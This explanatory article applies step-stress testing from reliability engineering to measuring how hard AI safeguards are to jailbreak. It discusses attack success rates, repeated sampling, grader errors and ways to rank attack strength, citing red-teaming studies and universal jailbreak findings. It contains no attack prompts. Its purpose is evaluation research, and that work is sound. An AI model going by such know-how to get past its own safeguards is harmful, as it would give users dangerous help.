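# Measuring AI Robustness as a Breaking Threshold with Step-Stress Tests

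## What a step-stress test is and what it would measure in an AI model

In a step-stress test, engineers raise the load on a product in stages and record when it fails. The load can be heat, voltage, pressure or anything else that hastens failure. They then fit a statistical model to the failures to estimate the product's strength, or its life in ordinary use. The method is a form of accelerated life testing, which industry began using soon after 1950.

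Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar problem. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters and monitors. Then they and outside testers attack those protections to see whether they hold. Testers usually report the share of attacks that succeeded, but an engineer would also want to know how hard the attackers had to push. If testers could rank attacks from weak to strong and apply them in stages, the level at which a model's protections fail might describe its robustness, as a breaking load describes a cable's strength. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) already lists accelerated testing among the methods that could carry over from machines to AI. Whether it does depends on whether assumptions that engineers worked out for bearings and capacitors also hold for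 AI models.

### Accelerated life tests

Reliable products take too long to fail for a test under normal use to show how long they last. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose schedule leaves eight months to test components that have to work for 10 or 15 years. Hardly any of them would fail in eight months of normal use, so the test would reveal little about whether they would last that long.

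One remedy is to use the product more often. The bearing in a certain washing machine has a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median drops to roughly ten months, provided the faster schedule doesn't change the number of cycles to failure. If a product already runs all day, engineers make the conditions harsher. Extra heat or humidity speeds up the chemistry of ageing, and higher voltage or pressure increases the stress on the unit relative to its remaining strength. Engineers then extrapolate from these harsh conditions to mild ones using an acceleration law, a formula that links stress to lifetime.

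The load can follow several patterns over time, which Jaenada, Millán and Pardo (2026) set out in *Robust Estimation in Step-Stress Experiments under Weibull Lifetime Distributions*. In a constant-stress test each unit stays at one level throughout. The analysis is simple, but the wait for failures can be long. In a step-stress test all units follow the same schedule: the level jumps at preset times, or after a preset number of failures, and stays flat between jumps, and whatever survives one level goes straight on to the next. A progressive-stress test raises the load continuously, a design that goes back to voltage tests in 1961. (There are cyclic tests too, in which the load goes up and down.)

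Step-stress tests are popular because they are quick. Jaenada and colleagues say they match the accuracy of constant-stress tests in less time and at lower cost. But the results are harder to analyze. Every unit that reaches the second stress level has already been through the first, so engineers need a rule for carry-over, the effect of earlier steps on the chance of failure at the present one. Most use the cumulative exposure model, which assumes that a unit's remaining life depends only on how much of its life has been used up, regardless of how.

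Some units usually outlast the test. Statisticians call such a result a censored observation, because the tester knows only that the unit would have failed at some point after the test ended. Leaving these units out of the analysis would make the product look weaker than it is.

### Two hundred capacitors

A design that Elsayed and Jiao published in 2002 has all of these parts. *Robust inference for an interval-monitored step-stress experiment under proportional hazards* (Balakrishnan, Jaenada and Pardo, 2024) revisits it. The design tests metal-oxide-semiconductor capacitors, which are small electronic components that store charge. The engineers wanted to estimate the capacitors' hazard rate over ten years of use at 50 °C. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment given survival so far. They had 200 capacitors and 300 hours for the test.

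Ten years is about 87,600 hours, roughly 290 times as long as the test could run. The plan was to hold the capacitors at 145 °C, then raise the survivors to 250 °C and keep them there until time ran out. The engineers set the 250 °C ceiling by judgement, because they feared that above it the capacitors might start to fail by some other mechanism. Such failures would be irrelevant to a component at 50 °C.

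Even the lower temperature in this test, 145 °C, is 95 degrees above the 50 °C that the forecast is for. The forecast therefore depends on the Arrhenius equation, which relates temperature to the speed of chemical reactions, and on the cumulative exposure model, which accounts for the time the surviving capacitors spent at 145 °C before the temperature was raised.

The example is better evidence about design than about accuracy, because Balakrishnan and colleagues simulated the failure counts from parameter values that Elsayed and Jiao had suggested. Their analysis shows how well different estimators recover those values, but not whether real capacitors lasted as long as forecast.

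### Strength and life

Strength is the load at which a unit breaks, and life is how long it lasts under a given load. A rope might hold 200 kilograms for a minute but break after a year under 80. Escobar and Meeker explain that a higher load speeds up failure because a unit fails when its strength drops below the applied stress. A unit under a light load must lose much of its strength before it fails, while a load greater than a new unit's strength breaks it at once.

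The capacitor test measures how long units last, whereas a breaking threshold measures strength. Strength is hard to isolate in a step-stress test because load and elapsed time rise together. If a unit fails in the third stage, the third load may have been more than it could ever have borne, the first two stages may have weakened it, or it might have failed at that hour even if the load had stayed at the first level. The record for that unit looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, engineers need either other units that stayed at a single load or an assumption about how wear builds up.

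### Tests that predict and tests that find faults

Escobar and Meeker distinguish two activities that engineers call "accelerated tests", which have different purposes. A quantitative accelerated test predicts failure in normal use. The people who run it generally know beforehand which kind of failure they are studying, and they justify the extrapolation with a physical theory or long experience with similar products.

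Engineers use qualitative accelerated tests to find weaknesses they can repair. The reliability statistician Wayne Nelson called these "elephant tests". The best known is the highly accelerated life test (HALT), which may combine vibration with rapid temperature swings. When something breaks, the engineers trace the root cause. If they decide the same failure could happen in real use, they change the design or the manufacturing process.

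Escobar and Meeker call it "very risky" to predict a product's performance in normal use from such a test, because the manufacturer uses the results to change the product before selling it. Some of the failures may also never occur in the field. Nelson describes a costly effort to remove one such fault, which only high stress had produced.

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), attack testing of AI models, or red teaming, has traditionally gathered qualitative information about a system's vulnerabilities, but researchers increasingly use numbers from it to argue that one system is safer than another. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows this shift. The institute, a government body, attacks models in partnership with their developers and helps fix the weaknesses it finds, a purpose close to that of HALT.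 It also publishes how long the attacks took. Once the developer has fixed a weakness, that time describes a version of the model that is no longer in service. A breaking threshold meant to be informative about future attacks would have to meet the standards of a quantitative test.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and success rates

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as refusal training, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, or monitoring for misuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets harmful help from a model despite its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology, though each study sets its own cut-off for "most". The UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Since every system in the institute's tests could be broken,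 it is more useful to compare how much work each one takes to break.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which has two versions. Chouldechova and colleagues define it as the fraction of attacks that a judge, human or automatic, marks as successful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe a common version that counts a request as broken if any of a permitted number of responses succeeds. If testers put 50 harmful requests to a model ten times each, and five of the requests get through once each, the success rate is 1% by attempts but 10% by requests.

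Neither figure shows how much effort a break took. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though the ninetieth attempt is no stronger than the first. A request-based success rate therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed as well as on the safeguard. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing mismatched success rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

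A matched budget removes that mismatch but still doesn't show how much effort each success took. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that a success counts the same whether it took one query or the entire budget, and proposes discounting each success according to the number of extra steps it needed. That helps, but the result is still a single average, so a model that breaks often after long effort can score the same as one that breaks rarely but immediately.

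### What a threshold would add

Two tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran on leading models released six months apart illustrate the gap most clearly. Both models fell to a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, and the two attacks performed about equally well, so success rates would barely distinguish the models. But the first break took an expert ten minutes, and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also reports a wide spread, with the cost of reliably breaking four leading models varying more than a hundredfold.

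The institute's two times should be compared with care, because the expert in the first test only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public, while the second test required a new jailbreak. The ten minutes exclude any earlier work by others. Even so, a buyer or regulator would learn more from these two times than from two success rates near 100%, which is most of the appeal of measuring a threshold.

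Let F(s) be the probability that the safeguard has failed by the time the test reaches stress level s. The breaking threshold for a chosen probability q is the lowest level at which F(s) reaches q. If q is one half, the threshold is the level by which half of all test runs have ended in a break. The definition uses a probability because the same attack on the same model can fail once and succeed the next time. It must also specify the test procedure, because an attack might work better or worse after an hour of other attacks than on its own.

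The equivalent of the 200 capacitors is less obvious. Each capacitor breaks once, and the differences between capacitors come from manufacturing, but testers can open any number of fresh conversations with the same model. The unit tested might be a single request, a whole conversation or an attacker's entire campaign, and F(s) means something different for each.

Repeating one unchanged attack ninety times measures something like life under a constant load, while a series in which each attack is stronger than the last is meant to measure strength. Expert hours are time under load if the expert keeps trying attacks of about the same quality, but they are closer to the load itself if more hours produce better attacks.

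### Conditions for a property of the safeguard

A breaking threshold would be a property of a safeguard, as a melting point is a property of tin, if it stayed the same when the tester, laboratory or schedule changed. Pan and colleagues require any reliability claim to have a defined failure, a specified range of operating conditions, and documented evidence. A claim based on an escalating attack test needs more than these, because it also depends on the assumptions of the step-stress method.

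1. Failure has to be clear. Some rule must sort every output into break or no break, and two people who apply it to the same output should get the same answer.
2. The stress scale has to have an order. For any capacitor 250 °C is a harsher test than 145 °C. An attack at level five would likewise have to be harder to withstand than one at level four, and not just for the model on which somebody built the scale.
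3. Testers have to know the carry-over. It may be large, small or zero, but without a figure for it they cannot tell a strong attack from a weak one that arrived late.
4. The estimator has to be sound. From an affordable number of runs, some of them censored because no break came, it should recover the threshold with error bars that are about as wide as they ought to be.
5. Any extrapolation needs a justification. The capacitor engineers had a law of chemistry to take them from 250 °C down to 50 °C, and a claim about attacks weaker or stronger than those in the test needs something to do the same job.
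6. The source of the stress has to be indifferent to the unit. An oven set to 250 °C stays at 250 °C however many capacitors have failed inside it, and the temperature that destroyed one batch does not become cheaper to reach for the next. The engineers' formulas take this so much for granted that they have no term for it.

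## What counts as a break when outputs are random

A language model can refuse a request, answer it a minute later and then refuse it again, whereas a failed capacitor stays failed and anyone with a meter can confirm it. Testers therefore have to decide how many answers to collect at each stress level, and which of them to count as harmful, before they can say at which level a safeguard broke.

### Why one prompt gets different answers

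A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, lower settings favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely one. Each token affects the ones after it, so an early draw can determine whether the answer is a refusal.

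In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this happens by giving 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and an automated grader labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received answers with different labels. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.

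Outputs can vary even at temperature 0, which should remove all randomness. Another of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of the requests at that setting. Larsen suspects that small rounding differences in the chips' arithmetic are the cause. A paper from Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), traces most of the variation in commercial services to server load. The server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, so a tester who sends the same prompt twice may get two different answers.

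Larsen's models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the much larger models that companies deploy. But the larger models also draw their tokens at random, so a break at any stress level has some probability p, and a single refusal shows only that p is less than 1.

### The chance of at least one break

If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance of at least one break in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, as given earlier. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N attempts fail.

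Suppose an attack works once in 2,000 attempts, so that p = 0.0005. The chance of seeing at least one break is about 5% in 100 attempts, about 39% in 1,000, and over 99% in 10,000. A tester who makes 100 attempts will probably report that the safeguard held, and one who makes 10,000 will almost certainly report that it broke, although they used the same attack on the same model.

Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model. When the model answered each request once, an automated grader found no harmful answers. When it answered each unchanged request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the same grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

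The formula assumes that every attempt is the same trial and that p is the same for every request, and both assumptions often fail. An attacker who learns from each refusal changes the attack between attempts. p also varies across requests, which can bring the pooled curve closer to a power law. The formula is still the right starting point for a fixed attack on a fixed request.

### What a clean run leaves open

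Testers who have seen no breaks can also use the formula in reverse to find an upper limit on p. They can reasonably rule out any value of p that would give n clean attempts in a row less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a limit of roughly 3/n once n is above 30 or so, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of an operation with a complication rate of zero.

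By this rule, 300 attempts without a break are compatible with a break rate near 1%, and an attacker who faces that rate needs only about 100 attempts on average. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same calculation for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that answers none of them harmfully could still have a failure rate of 0.57%. If the true rate were 0.1%, about 59% of such tests would find no failures, and a tester would need about 3,000 requests to reduce that share to below 5%.

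A step-stress test spreads its attempts over many levels, so there is even less evidence at each level. Ten attempts without a break at level three show only that p, the chance of a break on each attempt, is probably below 26% at that level.

These limits also depend on counting trials correctly. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew an answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers among them. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which is closer to what users would experience. Kaur also argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial would require someone else to start over.

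Developers' reports mix these units. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several results at or near zero and finds that one concerns repeated runs of a single task, while another counts tasks on which a model had 30 tries. A third allowed between 5 and 30 tries, depending on the task's complexity. The rule of three would give a different kind of limit in each case, and it can't give any limit when a developer reports "0%" without a denominator.

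### The first level that breaks

The obvious result to report from an escalating test, the first level at which the safeguard broke, depends heavily on how many attempts the testers made at each level.

Suppose the chance of a break on one attempt at stress level s is p(s) = 1/(1 + e^(8 − s)). This is a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts near zero, reaches one half at level 8 and flattens near one. The numbers are invented, but a safeguard that weakens steadily under stronger attacks might well follow a curve of this shape. At least one break in n attempts becomes more likely than not above the level s where 1 − (1 − p(s))^n = 1/2.

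| Attempts at the level | Level at which a break becomes more likely than not |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 |

On the lower part of the curve, p(s) falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each step down. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore lowers the apparent threshold by about 2.3 levels, without limit. Even at level 0, where about one attempt in 3,000 works, about 2,070 attempts give an even chance of a break.

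In a full test, breaks can also occur at the earlier levels. If testers start at level 1, go up one level at a time and make ten attempts at each, more than half of their runs will have ended by level 5, assuming no carry-over. With 1,000 attempts per level, more than half will end at level 1. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model with the same attacks and, because they made different numbers of attempts, disagree on whether the safeguard was moderately strong or failed at level 1.

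A breaking threshold therefore needs a stated number of attempts as well as a stated probability. Another laboratory can look for the level that gives a 50% chance of at least one break in 100 attempts, or the level that gives a 50% chance of a break on a single attempt. On this curve, the single-attempt threshold is level 8 however many attempts the testers make, because extra attempts only make the estimate of p(s) more precise. The single-attempt threshold is easier to compare between laboratories, but real attackers rarely stop after one try, so a regulator would probably also want the threshold for a realistic number of attempts.

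### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) takes its stress test directly from reliability engineering. It sends a model the same prompts many times at several sampling temperatures, using temperature as the stress in the way electronics tests use heat or voltage. Broadwater treats each answer as an independent trial and estimates p as the share of answers that fail. An answer fails if the grader doesn't label it safe and coherent, so failures include garbled text as well as harmful help.

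The first phase was a calibration on one small model, Google's Gemma 3N E4B. About 5.5% of its answers failed at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. On this evidence, raising the temperature increased failures, as a stress should, but the effect was modest and most of the failures already occurred at temperature 0.

The second phase compared four models: Gemma again, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 20B, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Broadwater took 90 new prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories. Every model answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. For contrast, Broadwater also scored the models by the usual benchmark method, using three answers per prompt at temperature 0.

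The pattern from the calibration did not recur. Three of the models barely changed with temperature, and GPT-OSS 20B failed less often at higher temperatures, in about 8% of answers at temperature 0 and about 3% at 0.8. Garbled text probably explains much of the drop. It made up 6.1% of the model's answers at temperature 0 and must have fallen by at least half at 0.8, where failures of every kind came to only about 3%. Larsen also found the lowest rate of full compliance at the highest temperature. Raising the temperature may make a model's answers more varied without making its safeguards easier to break. If so, temperature is a poor stand-in for a rising load.

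(In a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater gives the number of prompts as about 225 and says that failures in the comparison rose with temperature. Five prompts from each of 18 categories make 90, and the temperature results in the fuller paper don't show the rise.)

Broadwater calls the independence of answers a practical approximation. Answers from a deployed system may be correlated because they share a server or run into the same usage limits, which would make the error bars too narrow. Grouping answers by prompt adds to the problem. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If ρ were only 0.1, Broadwater's 9,000 answers per model at temperature 0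 would carry about as much information about the overall failure rate as 826 independent ones.

Broadwater's main finding is that repeated sampling reveals risks that benchmarks miss. Gemma and GPT-OSS had almost the same benchmark-style score, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1, but with 100 answers per prompt their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8% respectively. Extra sampling can't fully explain this, because three answers per prompt give a noisier estimate of p than a hundred do, but the same estimate on average. Applying Broadwater's scoring rule to the larger sample gives Gemma about 0.88, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large from 0.978. The two parts of the study must also have differed in how they scored the answers. More samples do reveal which prompts fail occasionally, and for every model the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the larger sample.

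### Which outputs count as failures

Broadwater then recalculated the failure rates of Gemma and GPT-OSS at temperature 0 under three definitions, each wider than the one before.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.36% | 1.26% | 4.25 |
| The above, plus answers with no explicit refusal | 19.50% | 1.72% | 11.37 |
| The above, plus incoherent text | 19.50% | 7.82% | 2.49 |

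GPT-OSS does better under all three definitions, but its advantage ranges from about two and a half times to more than eleven. The two models fail in different ways. Gemma often neither refused nor gave clearly harmful help, and it almost never produced gibberish, while GPT-OSS often produced gibberish and rarely gave such in-between responses. If both models followed logistic curves with the same slope as the one above, their thresholds would be about 1.5, 2.6 and 1.0 levels apart under the three definitions.

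The middle definition is stricter than it sounds. Under Broadwater's grading instructions, an answer to a request with harmful intent is safe only if it contains an explicit refusal, so a model fails if it steers the user towards something harmless without saying no. That rule may be sensible for a company that wants predictable refusals, but neither such an answer nor a page of gibberish is a jailbreak, because the user gets no harmful help. Only the first row of the table describes the right event for a breaking threshold.

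Testers still have to decide how to count answers that help a little. Larsen found that 24.9% of requests, averaged over the four models, changed label between runs when partial help was its own category. The figure fell to 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal. In a test that raises the load in stages, partial answers may well appear some levels before full ones, so the same run could yield an early or late threshold depending on whether partial help counts as a break. Testers can avoid choosing between the two after seeing the results by fixing the rule in advance or reporting both.

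### How grader errors create apparent breaks

Most laboratories can't afford to have people read tens of thousands of answers, so they use automated graders, either classifiers trained to grade or chat models given grading instructions. Broadwater had GPT-4o mini grade 72,620 answers and checked 100 by hand.

The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of attack, as *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also found. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of their 50 requests. A grader that looks only for stock phrases of refusal counted every request as broken, a trained classifier counted 80%, and a chat model counted 50%. One of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about 42%. Some of the "successes" were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case where the choice of grader changed which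 of two models looked weaker. Under fixed rules, one jailbreak succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but when a chat model did the grading, the rates were 64% and 36%.

False positives cause the most error at the bottom of the stress scale, where nearly every answer is harmless and could be wrongly flagged. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will, over 50 attempts per request, make about 39.5% of requests look broken when none are. If the same grader also catches every harmful answer, then on the logistic curve above, 100 attempts at level 1 have about a 9% chance of producing a real break but about a 67% chance of producing at least one flag. A test that stops at the first flag will therefore usually stop at level 1, although 100 attempts don't have an even chance of producing a real break until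 level 3.0. Only about one flag in twelve is genuine at level 1, compared with 99 in 100 at level 8, where half of all answers are harmful.

Real graders can be much worse than this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open-weight models had given under attack. It then tested four published graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and their accuracy was on average only slightly better than chance. The sample contained only answers that another automated grader had already flagged. This made it hard, because it excluded most of the plain refusals that any grader gets right, but flagged answers are also the ones that would end a step-stress test.

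The same study found that attacks that rely on heavy sampling benefit most from these mistakes. One such attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it looked like the most successful attack, but it came last once the researchers multiplied each success rate by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. That correction would be harder to apply in an escalating test. Precision changes with the stress level, as the one-in-twelve example shows, so testers would have to measure it at each level.

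Graders also miss real breaks, which makes a safeguard look stronger than it is. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares graders with human majority votes on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of its flags were correct. Three chat models had similar or better precision but caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. On the logistic curve with 1,000 attempts per level and no false positives, a grader that catches 65% would move the threshold from 0.7 to about 1.2, and one that catches 6% would move it to about 3.6. In Larsen's study, a chat model also graded inconsistently. It gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, so a small part of the instability there came from the grader.

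Adding more graders doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes requests on which several graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. It recommends collecting several flagged answers to each request instead of stopping at the first. For a threshold test, the safest rule is probably to pause the run at each flag until a person has read the answer. This would require little reading at low levels, where a grader with a 1% false-positive rate flags about one answer in a hundred. Somebody would also have to read a sample of the unflagged answers to catch the breaks that graders miss.

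## How to order attacks from weak to strong

The logistic curve in the previous section assumes that attacks have numbered levels and that a safeguard fails more often at each level than at the one below. Engineers can measure stress in volts, but testers of language models have to build their own scale. The possible scales vary widely, from the number of attempts to the persuasiveness of a message.

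### What makes voltage a good scale

Escobar and Meeker describe a test of insulation for electric generators, which must withstand 120 volts per millimetre of thickness in service. Engineers held 15 samples at each of five higher levels for up to 6,480 hours. No samples failed at 170 V/mm, three failed at 190, seven at 200, eleven at 210 and all 15 at 220.

Voltage works here for four reasons. Its levels have an order that doesn't depend on the sample, and failure becomes more likely as the level rises. The scale has one dimension, so nobody has to decide whether one mixture of stresses is harsher than another. Voltage in the laboratory is also the same stress as voltage in a power station, which fits Escobar and Meeker's advice to accelerate the variables that cause failures in actual use.

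Even voltage is a good scale only over a certain range. In a test of a different insulation at five levels from about 100 to 361 kV/mm, the analysts left out the highest level because a new kind of failure appeared there, probably from heat build-up.

Tests with two stresses need a rule for combining them. If temperature speeds up failure by the same factor at every voltage, engineers can multiply the two effects. Otherwise, the stresses interact, and engineers have to model the interaction, which can produce badly wrong predictions. In one analysis of light-emitting diodes, adding an interaction term improved the fit to the test data, but the model then predicted that the diodes would fail sooner in normal use than in the much harsher test.

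Sometimes variables interact only because of how the tester chose them. A sheet's thickness may act independently of volts per millimetre but can't act independently of total voltage, because the same voltage strains a thin sheet more than a thick one. Testers who count messages and conversations have a similar problem, since a hundred messages in one conversation are a different test from a hundred messages spread over fifty. According to *TestifAI* (2026), existing techniques for testing deep-learning models either overlook interactions or can't explore them.

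### Accelerated tests for software that doesn't age

*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) considers which of the engineers' methods would work on AI. Faster use carries over easily, since a company can drive an autonomous car 200 miles a day instead of 20, or call an algorithm more often. Faster ageing probably doesn't, because software usually doesn't age. Temperature and voltage don't apply either, so the paper suggests other stresses. Input-data acceleration gives the system harder inputs, such as noisy data, adversarial attacks or, for face recognition, pictures of identical twins. Environment acceleration puts the system in situations outside its training data.

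Pan and colleagues adopt these categories and list what engineers would have to reinterpret for AI. Stress becomes altered queries, unbalanced training data or "trap" content planted where an AI agent will read it. For agents, they also include corrupted memory and deliberately injected faults. Exposure, which for a capacitor is hours under load, becomes miles, task-hours or calls to software tools.

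A step-stress test needs levels of stress as well as kinds. It isn't obvious whether a corrupted memory is a stronger stress than a crashed tool. In one case that Pan and colleagues discuss, experimenters attacked an image classifier with changes of several sizes and counted its mistakes. Pan and colleagues treat both the size of the change and the mix of attack methods as stress, but only the size has a natural order.

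*Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Min, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents the failure rate of an AI system as the sum of λ_j × p_j over all types of stressing event, where λ_j is the rate at which events of type j arrive and p_j is the chance that one of them becomes a failure. The formula helps to separate two ways of increasing the stress on a system. Faster use raises λ_j. A stronger attack has to enter as a new type of event with a higher p_j, because in this model p_j depends only on the system's own properties. The formula can include any number of attack types, but it doesn't put them in order.

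### Image classifiers and the size of a change

The best precedent for an ordered scale comes from image classifiers, which assign pictures to classes. Hong and colleagues give an example in which adding a little noise to a picture of a horse makes a classifier label it a deer. The size of such a change is the stress, and researchers call its upper limit ε (epsilon).

Researchers measure the size of a change to an image in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 8/255 lets an attacker shift every pixel by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and white. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

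The minimum adversarial perturbation of a picture x, written δ*(x), is the smallest change that makes the classifier get x wrong. The size of this change is the picture's breaking threshold, so each picture has its own strength, like each of the 200 capacitors. Researchers usually plot ρ(ε), the share of test pictures whose threshold is above ε. This is the accuracy that remains when attackers may make changes up to size ε, and 1 − ρ(ε) is the failure curve F(s) from the first section.

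This curve can't rise as ε grows, whatever the classifier. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to eight steps may also change it by only four, so every attack available at one level remains available at the next. This depends on ε being the maximum size of a change rather than its exact size, because a particular change of size 8 can easily do less harm than a well-chosen change of size 4.

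*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) describes a training method that uses something very close to a step-stress schedule. It starts each attack at a small ε and multiplies ε by a fixed factor until the classifier fails or ε reaches a maximum. The method was motivated by concern about a "robustness cliff", where a model trained to resist changes up to one size fails abruptly against slightly larger ones.

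The whole curve is more informative than any one point on it. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 hardened classifiers and found that some of their curves cross. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking when the researchers varied ε under the ℓ2 norm. So two models can swap places depending on whether a tester reports the level that breaks 10% of pictures or the level that breaks half.

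Scionis and colleagues avoid the choice by ranking models on the area under the curve. That area equals the average breaking threshold if pictures the classifier gets wrong from the start count as zero. Using the area gives a single ranking, but a model with a few very fragile pictures can score the same as one that is moderately strong on all pictures.

Even this scale doesn't meet all the requirements that voltage does. It has a different version for each norm, and a model that resists small changes spread over the whole picture may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels. It also matches real attacks poorly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call limits on the size of a change "highly limited" as a model of real threats. Someone disguising malicious software, for instance, needs the program to keep working and doesn't care how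 many bytes change. Carlini and colleagues expect a model that fails under small changes to fail under realistic attacks too, but a model that resists small changes may still fail under realistic attacks.

The meaning of failure changes at the top of the scale, as it did for the overheated insulation. Small changes count as attacks because they don't change the true class. With a large enough ε, an attacker can turn the image of the horse into an image of a deer, which makes "deer" the correct label.

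### Why attacks and proofs bound the threshold from opposite sides

We usually can't compute δ*(x) exactly. An attack searches for a small change that fools the classifier. If it finds one of size d, the true threshold is at most d, though a better search might find a smaller change. An attack that finds nothing doesn't establish any bound, because the classifier may be strong or the search may be poor.

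A mathematical proof can supply a lower bound on the threshold. A picture's certified radius is a size r below which a proof shows that no change can fool the classifier. The true threshold then lies between r and the size d at which an attack succeeds. If a proof covers changes up to 2/255 and an attack succeeds at 6/255, the threshold is between those two sizes.

Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs of robustness where they are available, but they note that the methods of the time mostly worked on networks designed for the purpose, and that the best unproven defences appeared to be orders of magnitude more robust than the proven ones. They also note that a proof covers only the specific pictures it includes. Language models pose a more basic problem, because a proof needs a precisely defined set of permitted changes, and it is hard to see how anyone could define the set of all persuasive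 messages. A threshold from an escalating attack test on a language model is therefore an upper bound, and better attackers could lower it.

Accuracy can fall smoothly as attacks get stronger even when that upper bound is loose. *DRIFT* (2025) reports a defence whose accuracy fell gradually from 76% to 59% as ε rose tenfold, from 2/255 to 20/255. The attacker didn't know about the defence, and the paper describes the results as an upper bound on robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend increasing ε until attacks succeed every time. A defence that still gets most pictures right under very large changes is probably disrupting the attack's search for errors.

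Running attacks for longer can tighten the bound. Scionis and colleagues combined several attacks and gave the combination 4,000, 8,000 and then 12,000 queries (passes through the model) per picture, and the estimate improved each time. But running the same attack for longer may not help much if the method is wrong for the target. In *RobustBlack* (2024), one attack with four times its usual budget succeeded 2.56% of the time against a hardened classifier, compared with 81.08% against an ordinary version on the usual budget. The researchers concluded that a small budget did not explain the hardened model's resistance. The attack had no access to the model's internals, so an attacker with that access might do much better.

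### Seven scales for language models

Text has no accepted equivalent of ε, the limit on perturbation size used for image attacks. The number of words changed is a poor substitute, because changing one word can reverse a request's meaning and rewording the whole request can preserve it. The practical candidates for measuring attack strength are some property of the attacker or the amount of pressure in the message.

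| Scale | What it orders | Must failure rise along it? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Number of tries | Yes, if one break is enough | How good each try is |
| Conversation turns | Length of a conversation | Yes for "any break so far", no for the latest answer alone | What the messages contain |
| Computing power | Work done by an automated attack | Yes, if the attack keeps its successes | The quality of the search method |
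| Money | Total spending | Yes, within one campaign | Price changes and free public jailbreaks |
| Expert hours | Working time | Yes, within one campaign | Who the expert is and what others found earlier |
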